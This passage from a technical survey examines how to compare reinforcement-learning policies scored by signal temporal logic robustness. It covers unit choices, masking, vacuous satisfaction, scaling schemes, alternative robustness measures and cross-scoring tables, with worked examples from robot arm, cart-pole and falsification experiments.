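where p is the gripper's opening and p* the desired opening. This target is 0 until the gripper has come within 3 centimetres of the slot's centre and 100 afterwards. The outcome depends heavily on the coefficients. With equal coefficients, a fully open gripper on the way to the slot costs 100 per step, while being half a metre from the slot costs 0.5, so the robot has little reason to go anywhere. The term for the toaster also pays the arm for keeping its distance even when there is no danger of a collision. For the robustness reward, Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's margins to the size of the other predicates' margins, which is a manual choice too.

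Training took 80 iterations of ten episodes each, with about six seconds per episode, or about 80 minutes of movement for each reward. Li and colleagues removed the toaster during training and penalized the gripper for entering the space where the toaster would be. The table stayed, and hitting it ended the episode. A grid search over the coefficients would have taken far too long on a physical robot, so they tuned the competitor by hand and reported the best result.

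When the other policy's trajectories from every iteration were rescored against the same specification, the policy trained on robustness ended with a significantly higher score. It also succeeded in all ten of its final trials. The other policy, also tested in ten trials, did not always succeed because it never learned to time the gripper.

These trials are stronger evidence than the curves in one respect, because people can accept success at placing toast as a measure without accepting the scale of the robustness values. However, the trials compare only one finished policy per reward, and the reward that did worse depended on three hand-tuned coefficients. The experiment shows that the formula was easier to get right than this particular reward, but different coefficients might have narrowed the gap.

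### Separate scores for safety and success

Later researchers kept the argument about scales but replaced robustness with measures that none of the competing policies had trained on. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, split each task into safety requirements, one target and several comfort requirements, such as smooth steering. They score an episode by

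F = S + ½T + ¼C.

S is 1 if the episode meets every safety requirement and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the episode reaches the target and 0 otherwise. C is the share of steps at which each comfort requirement holds, averaged over the comfort requirements. An unsafe episode scores at most 0.75, and a safe episode that misses the target scores at most 1.25. Any episode that scores 1 or more is therefore safe, and any that scores 1.5 or more also reached its target. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same kind of measure for the same reason.

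Berducci and colleagues rescored policies both during and after training. For the learning curves, they ran ten episodes after every 10,000 training steps, with ten seeds per reward. For the finished policies, they ran 50 episodes and reported safety and success separately. On a course with holes and obstacles, a two-legged walker trained on the environment's original reward was safe in 84% of episodes but reached the end safely in only 29%. A walker trained on their own reward, which combines the requirements in order of importance through potential-based shaping, scored 85% on both measures. A third walker, trained on robustness as in Li and colleagues' work, was safe in 98% of episodes but never reached the end.

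Robustness worked well as a training reward in Li and colleagues' arm and toaster experiments but poorly in this one, where the tasks had more requirements and robustness was no longer the measure used to score the policies.

### Reward monitors and task completion

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) make the largest comparison of this kind among logic-based rewards in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026. They wanted to keep the formula without waiting until the end of an episode for the reward. A *reward monitor* is a small program that reads the states one at a time and gives a reward after each.

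The reward comes from one of two kinds of monitor. A Boolean monitor treats every predicate as true or false and gives reward only once the formula is satisfied. A quantitative monitor assigns every predicate a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully true, and gives reward in proportion to the formula's current value. The minimum and maximum rules are the same as for robustness, but "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, so scores are never negative. The monitor only has to store running minima and maxima. For "eventually always" it uses the latest value, because the last step determines the result on a finite trajectory. If the robot breaks a safety requirement, the monitor gives a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode.

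In the standard cart-pole task, for example, a cart must move to a goal position while balancing a pole. The value of "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. The value of "at the goal" grows with the cart's progress. The quantitative monitor's reward gives "eventually always at the goal" a weight of 2 and "always balanced" a weight of 4.

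Adalat and Belardinelli compared both monitors with a handcrafted reward in 12 simulated environments. For each environment, they defined a measure of *task completion*, a number between 0 and 1 that they compute at the last step of an episode and hide from the learner. They used this measure instead of total reward because the three sources give rewards at different times and in arbitrary amounts. In cart-pole, task completion is the average of the two predicate values. In the taxi environment, half of it is for picking up the passenger and half for the drop-off, with partial credit for getting closer.

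The six environments on small grids used *Q-learning*, which stores a separate value for each action in each state, with 500 training runs of 2,000 episodes. The other six used *proximal policy optimisation*, which makes small updates to a neural network, with ten runs of 500,000 steps (a million for the pendulum). The table gives average task completion in per cent.

| Environment | Handcrafted reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
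|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07 | 4.84 | 94.77 |
| Cart-pole | 44.67 | 30.92 | 33.34 |
| Mountain car | 39.82 | 37.04 | 42.28 |
| Pendulum | 74.39 | 45.03 | 72.11 |
| Frozen lake | 58.86 | 62.16 | 58.96 |
| Cliff walking | 85.33 | 84.38 | 84.95 |
| Taxi | 71.19 | 46.50 | 52.76 |
| Bipedal walker | 16.78 | 7.43 | 14.43 |
| Lunar lander | 57.45 | 43.44 | 45.61 |
| Island navigation | 96.81 | 76.37 | 76.72 |
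| Conveyor belt | 60.96 | 27.10 | 28.70 |
| Sokoban | 50.23 | 52.00 | 53.15 |

The quantitative monitor beats the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, and the handcrafted reward comes first in nine. The biggest gap between the monitors is in acrobot, where a two-part pendulum must swing its tip up to a target height. A learner that starts with random movements rarely reaches that height, so the Boolean monitor gives it almost nothing to learn from. The quantitative monitor also rewards upward speed and any height the tip reaches above the pivot, even if it falls short of the target.

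Adalat and Belardinelli conclude that the quantitative monitor consistently matches or outperforms the Boolean one, but in frozen lake the Boolean monitor does better by about three percentage points. In frozen lake, cliff walking and island navigation, both monitors use the same true-or-false predicates, because distances on a small grid tend to lead the learner towards obstacles. The differences in these three rows therefore cannot come from graded predicates. The quantitative monitor does better in all nine other rows, though in several of them the difference is no larger than in frozen lake.

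Some of the handcrafted rewards had an advantage because they use information about the environment that the learner cannot observe, whereas Adalat and Belardinelli restricted their formulas to what it can observe. The quantitative monitor also had an advantage, because the completion measure often reuses the quantities that the monitor rewards, as in cart-pole. Policies trained with the monitor were therefore partly trained on the measure used to score them.

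The percentages are also averages over every training episode. In the grid environments, the learner starts by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions is repeatedly multiplied by 0.9985 until it reaches 5%. If this happens once per episode, as is usual, it takes almost all of the 2,000 episodes, and about a third of all actions during training are random. A score of 85% in cliff walking could therefore come from a learner whose final policy never falls off the cliff.

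Adalat and Belardinelli also recorded when each learner's own reward stopped changing, a common sign that training is complete. In acrobot, the Boolean monitor's reward settled after about 600 episodes, with task completion below 5%. The handcrafted reward never settled by their criterion, but its learner completed 99% of the task.

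## Units and operators that change the ranking

Scoring every policy by the same formula puts their trajectories on one scale, but the formula usually mixes units. A robot's distance from an obstacle is in metres, its speed in metres per second, and its gripper's opening perhaps in per cent. Taking the minimum or maximum of such margins compares the numbers without their units, so the result depends on the choice of units, just as returns depended on the units of the reward.

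### Metres and metres per second

Suppose a delivery robot must always stay clear of obstacles and always stay below a speed limit. In every rollout, policy A's lowest margins are 0.30 m of clearance and 0.20 m/s below the limit. Policy B passes closer to obstacles but drives more slowly, so its lowest margins are 0.10 m and 0.90 m/s. The score for "and" is the smaller of the two margins, so A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.10. If clearance is measured in centimetres instead, A's margins become 30 and 0.20, and B's become 10 and 0.90. A still scores 0.20, but B now scores 0.90 and ranks higher, even though both policies behave exactly as before.

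| Units | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and m/s | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| cm and m/s | 0.20 | 0.90 | B |
| cm and cm/s | 20 | 10 | A |

A wins again in the last row because both margins have grown by the same factor. Multiplying all margins by one positive number multiplies every minimum and maximum by that number, so the robustness values keep their ranking. If each predicate's margin is multiplied by a different positive number, the ranking can change, but each margin keeps its sign, so every trajectory keeps its verdict and every policy its satisfaction rate.

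The choice of units therefore sets how much speed margin counts as equal to a given clearance. In metres and metres per second, 1 m of clearance counts the same as 1 m/s of speed margin. If 1 m counts as k m/s instead, A scores the smaller of 0.30k and 0.20, and B scores the smaller of 0.10k and 0.90. A ranks higher when k is below 2, they tie at 2, and B ranks higher above 2. An evaluation can report the value of k at which the ranking changes, so that readers can judge whether the ranking would survive a different but equally reasonable choice of units.

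A rough bound holds for any formula. If the factors for the predicates all lie between a and b, each positive robustness value is multiplied by a factor between a and b. A trajectory that scores more than b/a times as much as another therefore still ranks higher.

### Masking

In a car-testing example from Zhang and colleagues, the car's speed must be above 20 whenever the engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The robustness of this requirement at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20, and the score of the whole run is the lowest robustness at any moment.

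The engine-speed margin can run into the thousands, while the speed margin is in the tens. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 25, the margins are 1,000 and 5, so the robustness value at that moment is the larger one, 1,000. The speed could drop to 10 or rise to 90 without changing that value. This effect, in which one part of the formula determines the robustness value and hides the other parts, is called *masking*. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour raises its threshold to 240,000 and makes the gap between the two scales 60 times wider.

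Masking can also distort a comparison between two runs that both satisfy the formula. A car that never exceeds 3,000 rpm scores at least 1,000. A car that briefly reaches 5,000 rpm at a speed of 100 can score no more than 80. The gap between these scores mostly reflects the difference in rpm.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of units on *falsification*, the search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. The search algorithm tries different throttle and brake signals and moves towards those with lower robustness, until it finds signals that bring robustness below zero. It ranks trajectories by robustness to determine which is closer to a violation, and a comparison of policies relies on the same kind of ranking.

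One requirement that Zhang and colleagues tested was that a car's speed stay below a limit and its engine stay below 4,780 rpm. They multiplied the speed signal by several factors and adjusted the limit to match, without changing what the requirement meant. They then ran Breach, an established falsification tool, 30 times in each setting. The table shows the number of successful searches, averaged over five speed limits.

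| Factor applied to speed | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 |
| 1 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 |

For two of the five limits, Breach went from finding a violation in all 30 runs to finding none.

The factor of 10 made the search much worse than the original units did, even though it brings speed and engine speed to a similar numerical size, which would seem to prevent masking. Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the engine requirement, which the simulated car could not break. When the two margins were similar in size, Breach kept searching for ways to break that requirement. Dividing speed by 100 made the speed margin smaller than the engine margin, so the search turned to the speed requirement, which the car could break.

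Their own method works on one requirement at a time instead of combining the margins. It chooses the requirement by comparing how far each margin has already fallen relative to its highest value, a ratio in which the units cancel. It found a violation in 25 to 30 of the 30 runs for every speed limit and factor.

These experiments show that rescaling one signal can change the order of trajectories enough to make a working search fail. They count violations found, so they don't measure how often a change of units would reverse the ranking of two policies.

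### High scores for never touching the bowl

Masking occurred on a real robot when Kress-Gazit and colleagues evaluated six bowl-pushing policies. Their height requirement, meant to keep the gripper off the table, was "always (if contact > 100, then height > 0.25)". The contact signal is about 20 when the gripper touches nothing and more than 500 when it touches something.

At each step, the formula's value is the larger of 100 − contact and height − 0.25. If the gripper never touches anything, the first term stays at about 80, so the rollout scores at least that whatever the height. During contact, the first term falls below −400, so the value equals the height term and the rollout scores close to 0. The scores therefore cluster near 80 and near 0. One policy had most of its rollouts in the upper cluster because it usually failed to make contact. Another had mostly negative scores because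 its gripper was too low while pushing.

The highest scores therefore went to rollouts in which the robot never pushed the bowl. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, in which a trajectory meets an "if A then B" requirement only because A never happens. The problem could affect many specifications, since most of those used in industry have the form "always (if A then B)", according to Zhang and colleagues.

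Kress-Gazit and colleagues plotted every rollout, so the two kinds of behaviour were easy to tell apart, but an average would have hidden them. Suppose one policy pushes the bowl correctly in all ten rollouts, each with a height margin of 0.05. A second policy misses the bowl once, which scores 80, and pushes too low nine times, each with a margin of −0.05. The first policy averages 0.05. The second averages (80 − 0.45)/10, or about 8, even though it never completed the task properly.

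Rescaling the contact signal would shrink this gap but not solve the problem. If we divide the contact margin by 100, a rollout without contact still scores 0.8, far above a correct push. A satisfaction rate does not help either, because a robot that never moves meets the requirement every time.

One remedy is to add "eventually contact > 100" to the formula. A rollout without contact then scores 20 − 100 = −80, while a rollout with contact still scores its height margin. This works because pushing the bowl is part of the task. A similar addition would be unfair in a requirement such as "if a pedestrian steps out, brake", since the robot does not control whether a pedestrian appears. There, it is better to report how often the condition occurred and to score only the rollouts in which it did.

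### Putting the margins on one scale

The simplest way to reconcile units is to choose scaling factors by hand, as Li and colleagues did when they rescaled the gripper's opening in the toaster experiment. This is reasonable if the designer can justify them, for instance by arguing that 10 cm of clearance matters as much as 0.5 m/s of speed margin. The factors belong in the specification and, like its thresholds, should be fixed before anyone sees the rollouts.

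*Range-based scaling* divides each margin by the largest value it can take. Suppose the delivery robot can be at most 1 m from the nearest obstacle and its speed limit is 1.5 m/s, so its largest speed margin is 1.5 m/s, when it is stationary. Policy A's scaled margins are 0.30 and 0.13, and B's are 0.10 and 0.60. A ranks higher because its smaller margin is 0.13 and B's is 0.10. Switching from metres to centimetres doesn't change the scaled margins, because it multiplies each distance margin and its range by the same factor.

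However, the ranges now determine how much clearance counts relative to speed. In a narrower corridor, with a greatest possible clearance of 0.5 m, the same clearances of 0.30 m and 0.10 m become 0.60 and 0.20. B then scores higher, by 0.20 to 0.13. Ranges can also be hard to establish. A speed limit gives a natural maximum for the speed margin, but the distance to an obstacle in an open field has no natural maximum.

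#### Scaling after the minimum

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) divides by a range after computing the robustness. Its example formula requires a car's speed to stay below 50 for the first 10 time units, or its engine speed to exceed 2,700 rpm at some point in the first 30. Speed lies between 0 and 120 and engine speed between 0 and 4,800, so the largest possible margins are 50 for speed and 2,100 for engine speed. In the example run, the highest speed in the first 10 time units is 5 and the highest engine speed is 1,000. The speed part scores 45 and the engine-speed part scores −1,700, and "or" takes the larger, 45.

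Dividing 45 by 2,100, the largest margin anywhere in the formula, gives about 0.02, which wrongly suggests that the run barely met the requirement. Peltomäki and Porres instead divide by the *effective range*, the range of the predicate that produced the result. This gives 45/50 = 0.9, which correctly indicates a comfortable margin.

Effective-range scaling makes a single score easier to interpret, but it does not prevent masking, because the minimum or maximum selects a predicate in the original units before scaling. In the delivery example, with ranges of 1 m and 1.5 m/s, A's raw score of 0.20 comes from its speed, so its scaled score is 0.20/1.5 = 0.13. B's raw score of 0.10 comes from its clearance and stays at 0.10. In centimetres, A still scores 0.13, but B's raw score is now its speed margin of 0.90, which scales to 0.60. The winner therefore changes from A to B, as it did without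 scaling. Peltomäki and Porres also set the score of every violation to 0, which suits their search for violations but makes a slight violation indistinguishable from a serious one.

#### Scaling by successful examples

*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to turn a video of a task into several STL formulas, then estimates their thresholds and scales from successful robot trajectories. The scale s of a formula is a quantile of its absolute robustness on these trajectories. For example, a 90% quantile would be the value that 90% of the results do not exceed. The system converts each robustness value ρ to tanh(ρ/s), which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. It then averages the results over the formulas to produce part of the training reward.

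A robustness of s becomes 0.76, a robustness of 3s becomes 0.995, and larger values barely increase the result. A formula therefore can't dominate the average just because its robustness values are large. If all the predicates in a formula share a unit, changing that unit scales ρ and s by the same factor and doesn't affect the result.

The scaling applies to whole formulas, so one predicate can still mask another within a formula. In the bowl example, suppose successful rollouts gave a scale of 0.05. A push with a height margin of 0.02 would score tanh(0.4) = 0.38, while a rollout without contact would still score 1, so the scaling limits the advantage of doing nothing but doesn't remove it.

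Averaging over formulas also loses the sign guarantee. If two formulas score 0.76 and a third scores −0.76, the average is 0.25 although the trajectory breaks one requirement. Comparing policies with this scaling also requires taking the scales from one reference data set. If each policy's scale came from its own rollouts, a policy with small margins would have them divided by a small number, which would inflate its scores.

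Atasever and colleagues used the scaled scores only for training and evaluated the finished manipulation policies with the simulator's own success conditions. Policies trained with the scaled scores met the condition at least once in 85.8% of episodes, averaged over four tasks, compared with 81.5% for policies trained on the simulator's built-in reward. This supports using the scaling in a training reward, but it doesn't test whether the scaled values rank policies correctly.

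#### Keeping the requirements apart

Reporting a separate score for each requirement avoids having to weigh metres of clearance against metres per second of speed margin. A has the better clearance (0.30 m against 0.10 m) and B has the better speed margin (0.90 m/s against 0.20 m/s), whichever units are used.

Separate scores also show where a policy fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies that had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. An evaluator answered a list of yes-or-no questions after each run:

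| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole task | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Picked the pancake up | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |

The overall success rate makes policy C look useless, but it flipped the pancake every time and almost always failed at the next step.

The drawback of separate scores is that they may not produce a winner. If A is better on one requirement and B on another, somebody has to decide which requirement matters more. Anyone who combines the requirements into a single robustness value also makes that decision through the choice of units, often without noticing.

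### Averages, smoothing and time

Even when every margin is in the same unit, the min/max rules score a run by a single moment. A robot that passes 0.08 m from an obstacle once and otherwise keeps far away gets the same score for "always clear" as one that stays 0.08 m away throughout. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, mostly to make robustness a better training signal, and these can rank the same trajectories differently.

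#### Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the minimum and maximum by averages. Their measure, *AGM robustness*, first rescales every signal to lie between −1 and 1, so it needs known ranges. The margin of a predicate is half the difference between signal and threshold, which keeps it between −1 and 1 as well. For n margins m₁, …, m_n, the rules are:

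| Operator | If satisfied | If violated |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | ((1 + m₁) × … × (1 + m_n))^(1/n) − 1 | the average, counting positive margins as 0 |
| "or", "eventually" | the average, counting negative margins as 0 | 1 − ((1 − m₁) × … × (1 − m_n))^(1/n) |

Mehdipour and colleagues prove that AGM robustness always has the same sign as min/max robustness. When an "and" is satisfied, every factor is above 1, so the root is also above 1 and subtracting 1 gives a positive result. When an "and" is violated, the result is negative because it is an average of numbers that include at least one negative and no positives.

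The new rules reward good behaviour at every step, which may not be what the formula was meant to express. "Eventually near the goal" is satisfied by a single visit, but under AGM robustness a run that stays near the goal scores higher than one that passes through. For violations, duration counts as well as depth. Over five steps, a single collision with a margin of −0.10 scores −0.02, while a light scrape of −0.03 at every step scores −0.03. The min/max rules score these runs −0.10 and −0.03, which reverses their ranking. If one hard collision does more damage than a long scrape, the min/max ranking is better.

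#### Smoothed robustness

Smoothing serves algorithms that improve a trajectory by following the slope of its score, since minima and maxima have kinks where the slope jumps. The usual smooth version of the minimum is

−(1/β) ln(e^(−βm₁) + … + e^(−βm_n)),

where larger values of β bring it closer to the true minimum. The result can be up to ln(n)/β too low, and the matching formula for the maximum can be too high by the same amount. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that a positive score then proves nothing unless it exceeds a preset threshold.

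The error also grows with the length of a run. With β = 10 and a constant margin of 0.10, the smoothed score for "always" is −0.06 after five steps and −0.43 after 200. A policy with longer episodes would appear worse, even though both runs satisfy the formula by the same margin.

*Video2STL* uses a smoothing rule that keeps the sign of the score. For "and", it averages the margins m with weights proportional to e^(−βm), so smaller margins count more. If any margin is negative, the average includes only the negative ones, so good behaviour elsewhere cannot turn a violation into a positive score.

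Two runs of five steps show how much the choice of measure matters. The steady run has a margin of 0.10 from the obstacle at every step. The uneven run has a margin of 0.08 at one step and 0.40 at the other four. For simplicity, the margins are already on the AGM scale. Both runs satisfy the specification "always clear of the obstacle".

| Measure | Steady run | Uneven run | Sign always correct? |
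|---|---|---|---|
| Min/max | 0.10 | 0.08 | Yes |
| AGM | 0.10 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Ordinary smoothing, β = 10 | −0.06 | 0.06 | No |
| Sign-preserving smoothing, β = 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Yes |

Only min/max ranks the steady run higher. A disturbance that lowered every margin by 0.09 would make the uneven run, but not the steady run, hit the obstacle, so min/max gives the right order if the worst case matters most. Mehdipour and colleagues argue that AGM robustness better reflects how well a specification would withstand disturbances, but this run's score of 0.33 does not mean it can lose 0.33 of margin at every step.

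#### Time robustness

Donzé and Maler's *time robustness* measures tolerance to changes in timing instead of position. In one version, each predicate is scored by how long it has kept its current truth value, with a minus sign if it is false. The min/max rules then combine these durations, so the sign guarantee still holds.

Suppose a gripper must be near its goal by step 20. One run arrives at step 5 and stays, with a best margin of 0.10. Another arrives at step 19 and reaches a margin of 0.15. Ordinary robustness ranks the late run higher, 0.15 to 0.10, but time robustness ranks the early run higher because it arrives 15 steps before the deadline instead of 1.

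Every predicate's value is now a duration, so nobody has to convert metres into metres per second. However, the size of a margin no longer affects the score, so a robot that passes one millimetre from an obstacle can score as well as one that passes a metre away.

### Which properties a measure can combine

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied which properties a robustness measure can have at the same time. They concentrate on "and", because the rules for "or", "always" and "eventually" follow from it and "not". Their list has six items:

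- *Soundness*: the sign shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula.
- *Idempotence and commutativity*: equal margins give back their common value, and the order of the requirements does not matter.
- *Weak smoothness*: the score has no jumps, and no kinks wherever a single margin is the smallest.
- *Shadow-lifting*: if all the margins are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the score.
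- *Boundedness*: the score lies between the smallest and the largest margin.
- *Scale-invariance*: multiplying all margins by a common factor multiplies the score by that factor.

Min/max lacks shadow-lifting, so a learner gets no credit for partial progress. If three margins are all 0.1, improving one or two of them leaves the minimum at 0.1. Varnai and Dimarogonas also list weak smoothness as missing, but the minimum meets their definition because it equals the smallest margin wherever a single margin is smallest. AGM robustness has shadow-lifting but lacks scale-invariance and jumps when a requirement changes from violated to satisfied.

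No measure can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. Suppose a measure scores two requirements together. If the first margin passes through zero while the second is positive, soundness requires the score to change sign, so the score is 0 when the first margin is 0. The same holds with the roles reversed. Raising either margin alone from the point where both are 0 therefore leaves the score at 0, so its slope in both directions is 0. If the score were smooth there, raising both margins to a tiny value ε would give a score far smaller than ε, but idempotence requires it to be exactly ε.

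Shadow-lifting also rules out associativity, the property that the placement of brackets does not change the result. For margins of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, AGM robustness is 0.19 if "and" joins all three at once, 0.24 if it joins the first two and then joins the result with the third, and 0.17 if it joins the last two first. Min/max robustness is 0.1 in all three cases. The three formulas have the same meaning, but under AGM a policy's rank could depend on where the brackets are placed.

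Varnai and Dimarogonas construct a measure with all six properties. When every margin is positive, it is a weighted average in which margin m has the weight

e^(−ν(m − m_min)/m_min),

where m_min is the smallest margin and ν controls how strongly the average favours it. A similar rule covers violations. With ν = 3, the value they used in their simulations, the steady and uneven runs score 0.10 and 0.08, the same as under min/max.

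The new measure is scale-invariant only when all margins are multiplied by the same factor, so it does not solve the problem of mixed units. With clearance in metres and speed in metres per second, it gives policy A 0.22 and policy B 0.10. With clearance in centimetres, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.90, so B ranks higher, as it did under the earlier measure.

Varnai and Dimarogonas also show that any measure with all six properties must sometimes fall when a margin improves. Suppose one requirement has a margin of −1. If the other margin is also −1, the new measure gives −1. Raising the second margin to −0.6 raises the score to −0.92, as shadow-lifting requires, but raising it further to +1 brings the score back to about −1. A policy that breaks both requirements can therefore outrank one that breaks the first equally badly and meets the second. Neither min/max nor AGM robustness can produce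 this reversal.

Such a measure may still help a learner, because its early rise rewards small improvements. That benefit does not apply when comparing finished policies, so it is hard to justify a measure that ranks a clearly worse policy higher.

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested how well three of these measures work for learning policies. Their simulated robot is a point that moves in a plane at a speed of at most 1. It has to visit each of two circular regions within every 4-second window of a 10-second run. One of the two natural solutions is impossible because the robot would have to cover a distance of 1.11 in one second. The learning algorithm started with no, weak or strong guidance towards the possible solution. The table shows how many of the 25 learning runs in each setting found a feasible solution.

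| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min/max | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New measure | 60% | 100% | 100% |

In the successful runs, the new measure led to a satisfying trajectory 20–25% faster than min/max, but without guidance, min/max found a feasible solution more often. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that AGM robustness did poorly because this learning algorithm works badly when the score jumps, so the ranking might have been different with another algorithm. One small task is not enough to show which measure trains best, and they call for tests on a wider range of problems.

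The comparison used how soon each run first satisfied the task, not the height of its learning curve, because only the sign of a score means the same thing under all three measures.

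## When one policy was trained on the measure

In the arm and toaster experiments, Li and colleagues compared all the policies by robustness, which was also the reward that some of them had trained on. Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what the scores are supposed to show.

### The case for judging by robustness

The argument that Li and colleagues give for their choice has three premises:

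1. Returns under different rewards are on different scales, so a comparison needs one common measure.
2. Hand-written rewards are ambiguous, because the meaning of a return depends on the chosen coefficients.
3. Robustness has a fixed meaning, because a value above zero guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the specification.

The comparison needs a common measure, but many measures would work. For example, the discrete reward from the arm task and the time taken to reach the goal can each score any recorded trajectory.

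A hand-written reward is an exact function once its coefficients are set. The ambiguity is in the total, because different behaviours can produce the same return. In the first arm task, where the discrete reward is 5 per step near the goal and −2 per step inside an obstacle, a return of 730 could come from a gripper that arrives after 54 of the 200 steps and touches nothing, or from one that arrives after 50 steps but spends ten steps inside an obstacle. Only the first run satisfies the specification, and the sign of the robustness distinguishes the two. The coefficients also determine which part of the task counts most, as in the toaster reward.

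Only the sign of a robustness score has a fixed meaning. Min/max and AGM robustness always agree on the sign, but they ranked the steady and the uneven run past the obstacle in opposite orders. The premises therefore support using robustness to test whether a run succeeded, but they don't establish that a lead of 0.1 is meaningful.

### The home advantage

Every training update pushed the robustness-trained policies towards a higher score on the scale used for the final comparison. The other policies' robustness rose only to the extent that their own rewards happened to favour the same trajectories.

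This can give one policy a large lead over another that does the task equally well. The discrete reward is the same 5 anywhere within 0.2 of the goal, so a policy trained on it gains nothing by moving closer. Suppose it always stops at a distance of 0.19, while a robustness-trained policy always stops at 0.05, and both stay well clear of the obstacles. Both satisfy the specification every time, but their scores are 0.01 and 0.15. Someone who only wanted the gripper within 0.2 of the goal has no reason to prefer either policy.

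Li and colleagues describe the hand-written rewards as heuristics meant to capture the same specification, which suggests a good reply to this objection. If the specification is the task, a sensible designer would optimise it directly, and the comparison is fair even when a policy loses because its reward was a poor substitute.

The reply holds if the designers of all the rewards would accept the formula as a statement of their goal, and if the comparison is about whether runs satisfy it. The second arm task meets these conditions, since the discrete reward produced no useful policy. The objection holds when the lead is extra margin that nobody asked for, or when the rewards express different goals. Suppose one driving policy learned from people who preferred smooth rides, and another was trained on a formula about clearance and speed. If the second policy scores higher on the formula, we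 learn very little, because it was trained to do that.

Training a policy on a measure does not guarantee the highest score on it. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) converts an STL formula into an automaton that uses clocks to track progress through the formula, and derives the reward from the automaton's acceptance condition. Policies trained this way reached higher robustness and higher satisfaction rates than policies trained on robustness-based rewards. Both kinds of policy were trained on the same specification, but only the lower-scoring ones were trained on robustness itself.

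*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares maximising robustness with maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. In some cases, when training stopped early, maximising robustness gave better results on both measures, even though the other policy was trained on probability. This is likely because a graded score gives a learner more information than a yes or no.

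### Scoring every policy under every reward

A *cross-scoring table* shows the advantage a policy has on the measure it was trained on. The table has a row for each policy and a column for each measure, including every training reward and the specification. We can compare numbers within a column because they share units, but not across a row.

Suppose that, for the first arm task, policy D was trained on the discrete reward and policy R on robustness. D takes a tight route, passes an obstacle with a clearance of 0.02 and arrives after 50 steps. R takes a wider route, keeps a clearance of 0.12 and arrives after 70 steps. Both finish within 0.05 of the goal.

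| | Discrete return | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 750 | 0.02 |
| Policy R | 650 | 0.12 |

Each policy wins on its own measure, so the table has no overall winner. The choice between them is a trade-off between 20 steps of time and 0.10 of clearance.

Suppose D's training had gone worse. D now arrives after 90 steps, five of them inside an obstacle at a depth of up to 0.03. Its discrete return is 110 × 5 − 5 × 2 = 540.

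| | Discrete return | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 540 | −0.03 |
| Policy R | 650 | 0.12 |

R scores higher in both columns, and its win under the discrete reward can't be explained by training, since D was the policy trained on that reward. No policy can have a higher expected return than the optimal one, so D must not be optimal for its own reward, perhaps because the reward was hard to learn from or because training stopped too early. With more training, the results in the second table might look like those in the first.

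Li and colleagues plotted only the robustness scores. They had recorded the trajectories of the robustness-trained policies, so they could have scored them by the hand-written rewards with little extra work. If those policies had also won on the hand-written rewards, that would have answered most of the objection.

Cross-scoring is less reliable when the rewards are learned, because a learned reward function's values may be nearly arbitrary for behaviour unlike the data it was fitted to. If a policy scores badly under a rival's learned reward, watching some of the rollouts can help show whether the problem lies in the policy or the reward.

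### A cart-pole policy on its rival's ground

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, compare a formula-trained policy with others on the ordinary reward. In their cart-pole task, the ordinary reward is 1 for every step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. An episode lasts at most 500 steps. Their stricter formula requires the pole to stay within 2 degrees and the cart within 0.5 units at all times. It also requires that, from every moment on, the cart's speed eventually drops below 0.01.

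Their method computes scores before the episode ends. It cuts the trajectory into short pieces, here 15 steps long, and rewards each state by the robustness of the rest of its piece. For this task, they also replaced the minimum and maximum with multiplication and addition, in a variant that keeps scores between 0 and 1. Both agents used the same learning algorithm with the same settings.

The formula-trained agent balanced the pole for longer than the agent trained on the ordinary reward, from early in training. *Structured Rewarding using STL*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's poster on the same experiment, adds that it also collected more total reward per episode. This is hardly a separate finding, because the ordinary reward gives one point per step and so mostly measures how long the pole stays up. But it is better evidence than a higher robustness would have been, because the ordinary reward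 is the measure the other agent was trained on.

The robustness column is missing here, but Balakrishnan and Deshmukh describe what they would expect to see in it. Agents trained on the ordinary reward typically let the cart drift slowly to one side, because the episode ends before the cart leaves the track. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh added the speed requirement to the formula to prevent this known fault, so a better score on the formula would have been only weak evidence for their policy.

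The algorithm evidently learned faster with the formula-based reward under these settings. The experiment does not support the poster's broader conclusion that the traditional reward tends to produce a worse final policy. Cart-pole is easy enough for much simpler algorithms to solve, and a policy that was optimal for the traditional reward could not have done worse on it.

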